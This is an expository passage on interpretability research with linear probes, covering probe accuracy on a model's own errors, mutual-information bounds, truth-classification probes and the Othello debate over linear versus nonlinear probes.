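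With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly in 20% of trials. In 64% of its errors, it gave another word from the set. On these trials, a linear probe on the final layer identified the correct word 74% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. A probe on a middle layer did so 8% of the time, and one on the embedding layer did no better than chance.

The model chose a wrong word from the set on 51% of all trials, and the probe was right on 74% of those. Even if the probe failed on every other trial, it would be right on 38% of all trials, nearly twice as often as the model. The final layer therefore contained correct answers that a linear probe could extract but the model's output layer did not.

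Karim and colleagues express this in terms of mutual information. If Ŷ is the model's answer and f(H_k) the probe's, then

I(Y;H_k) − I(Y;Ŷ) ≥ I(Y;f(H_k)) − I(Y;Ŷ).

If the probe's answer contains more information about the correct word than the model's answer does, the model has provably left information unused. Higher probe accuracy alone does not prove this, because a model that always answered with the word after the correct one on a fixed list would never be right, yet its answers would fully determine the correct ones. Karim and colleagues also note that converting the probe's accuracy on error trials into bits gives only a rough indication, not a strict bound.

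The case is stronger with 512 tokens of filler, where the model never gave the correct word. If it always gave the competing word, which was drawn at random from the other 49, its answer contained only 0.03 bits about the correct one. The probe was right on at least 38% of all trials, so by Fano's inequality its output contained at least about 1.2 bits about the correct word.

By this definition, though, unused information is almost unavoidable in a left-to-right model. According to the injectivity theorem, the last token's vector almost surely determines the whole prompt, so apart from rounding it always contains all 5.6 bits about the correct word, and every mistake leaves information unused. These mistakes are notable because a linear probe could have corrected many of them.

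The probe's accuracy on the model's errors fell from 74% to 39% when the filler doubled in length. Karim and colleagues attribute the model's failures to information that decays with distance. But if the theorem applies and the vector still determines the prompt, the drop is a loss of linear accessibility rather than of information. Repeating the correct value every 128 tokens raised the number of correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400, even with 1,024 tokens of filler.

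Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, draw a similar conclusion from weaker evidence. They describe a probe that classified statements as true or false with 94% accuracy at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. Such probes do best in the middle layers, and Keller and Eisenmann infer from this that the model often determines the truth early on, even if its later layers produce a wrong answer. The probe was tested on clearly true and false statements, so its accuracy does not show what the middle layers contain when the model makes a mistake. Showing that requires testing the probe on the model's own errors, as Karim and colleagues did.

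### The case for linear probes

Researchers often prefer simple probes because a complex probe may learn the task itself, a worry familiar from the dispute over BERT. Pimentel and colleagues call this preference received wisdom. But simple probes can miss information that complex ones find. In the Othello experiments, nonlinear probes recovered the state of the board, while linear probes using the labels people would naturally choose did not.

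Nanda and colleagues reply that the problem was the labels, and that linear readability has practical advantages. The parts of a transformer add their outputs to a shared state, so a linear probe's score is the sum of contributions from each part. They used this to trace how the network tracks empty squares. The first layer's attention heads copy each move to later positions, along a direction almost opposite to the probe's "empty" direction (the average cosine was −0.86). A linear probe for empty squares was 76.8% accurate before this step and 98.9% accurate after it.

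A researcher can keep redefining a property until a linear probe finds it, which weakens the claim that a network represents something linearly. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this problem with an example from physics. If a neuron's activation equals the square of the distance between two objects, the network represents distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, and Newton's law of gravitation uses squared distance. For Othello, the choice of "mine" and "yours" as labels has support beyond the probe's accuracy, because adding those directions to the network's activations changed its predicted moves as the rules require.

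Garg addresses the gap between reading and use by treating the two methods as complementary. Researchers can use the floor and ceiling to judge how much they can learn from a probe score before altering the activations. Garg recommends choosing O before looking at the scores. If several choices are reasonable, researchers should report the result for each, from the simplest O to the richest.
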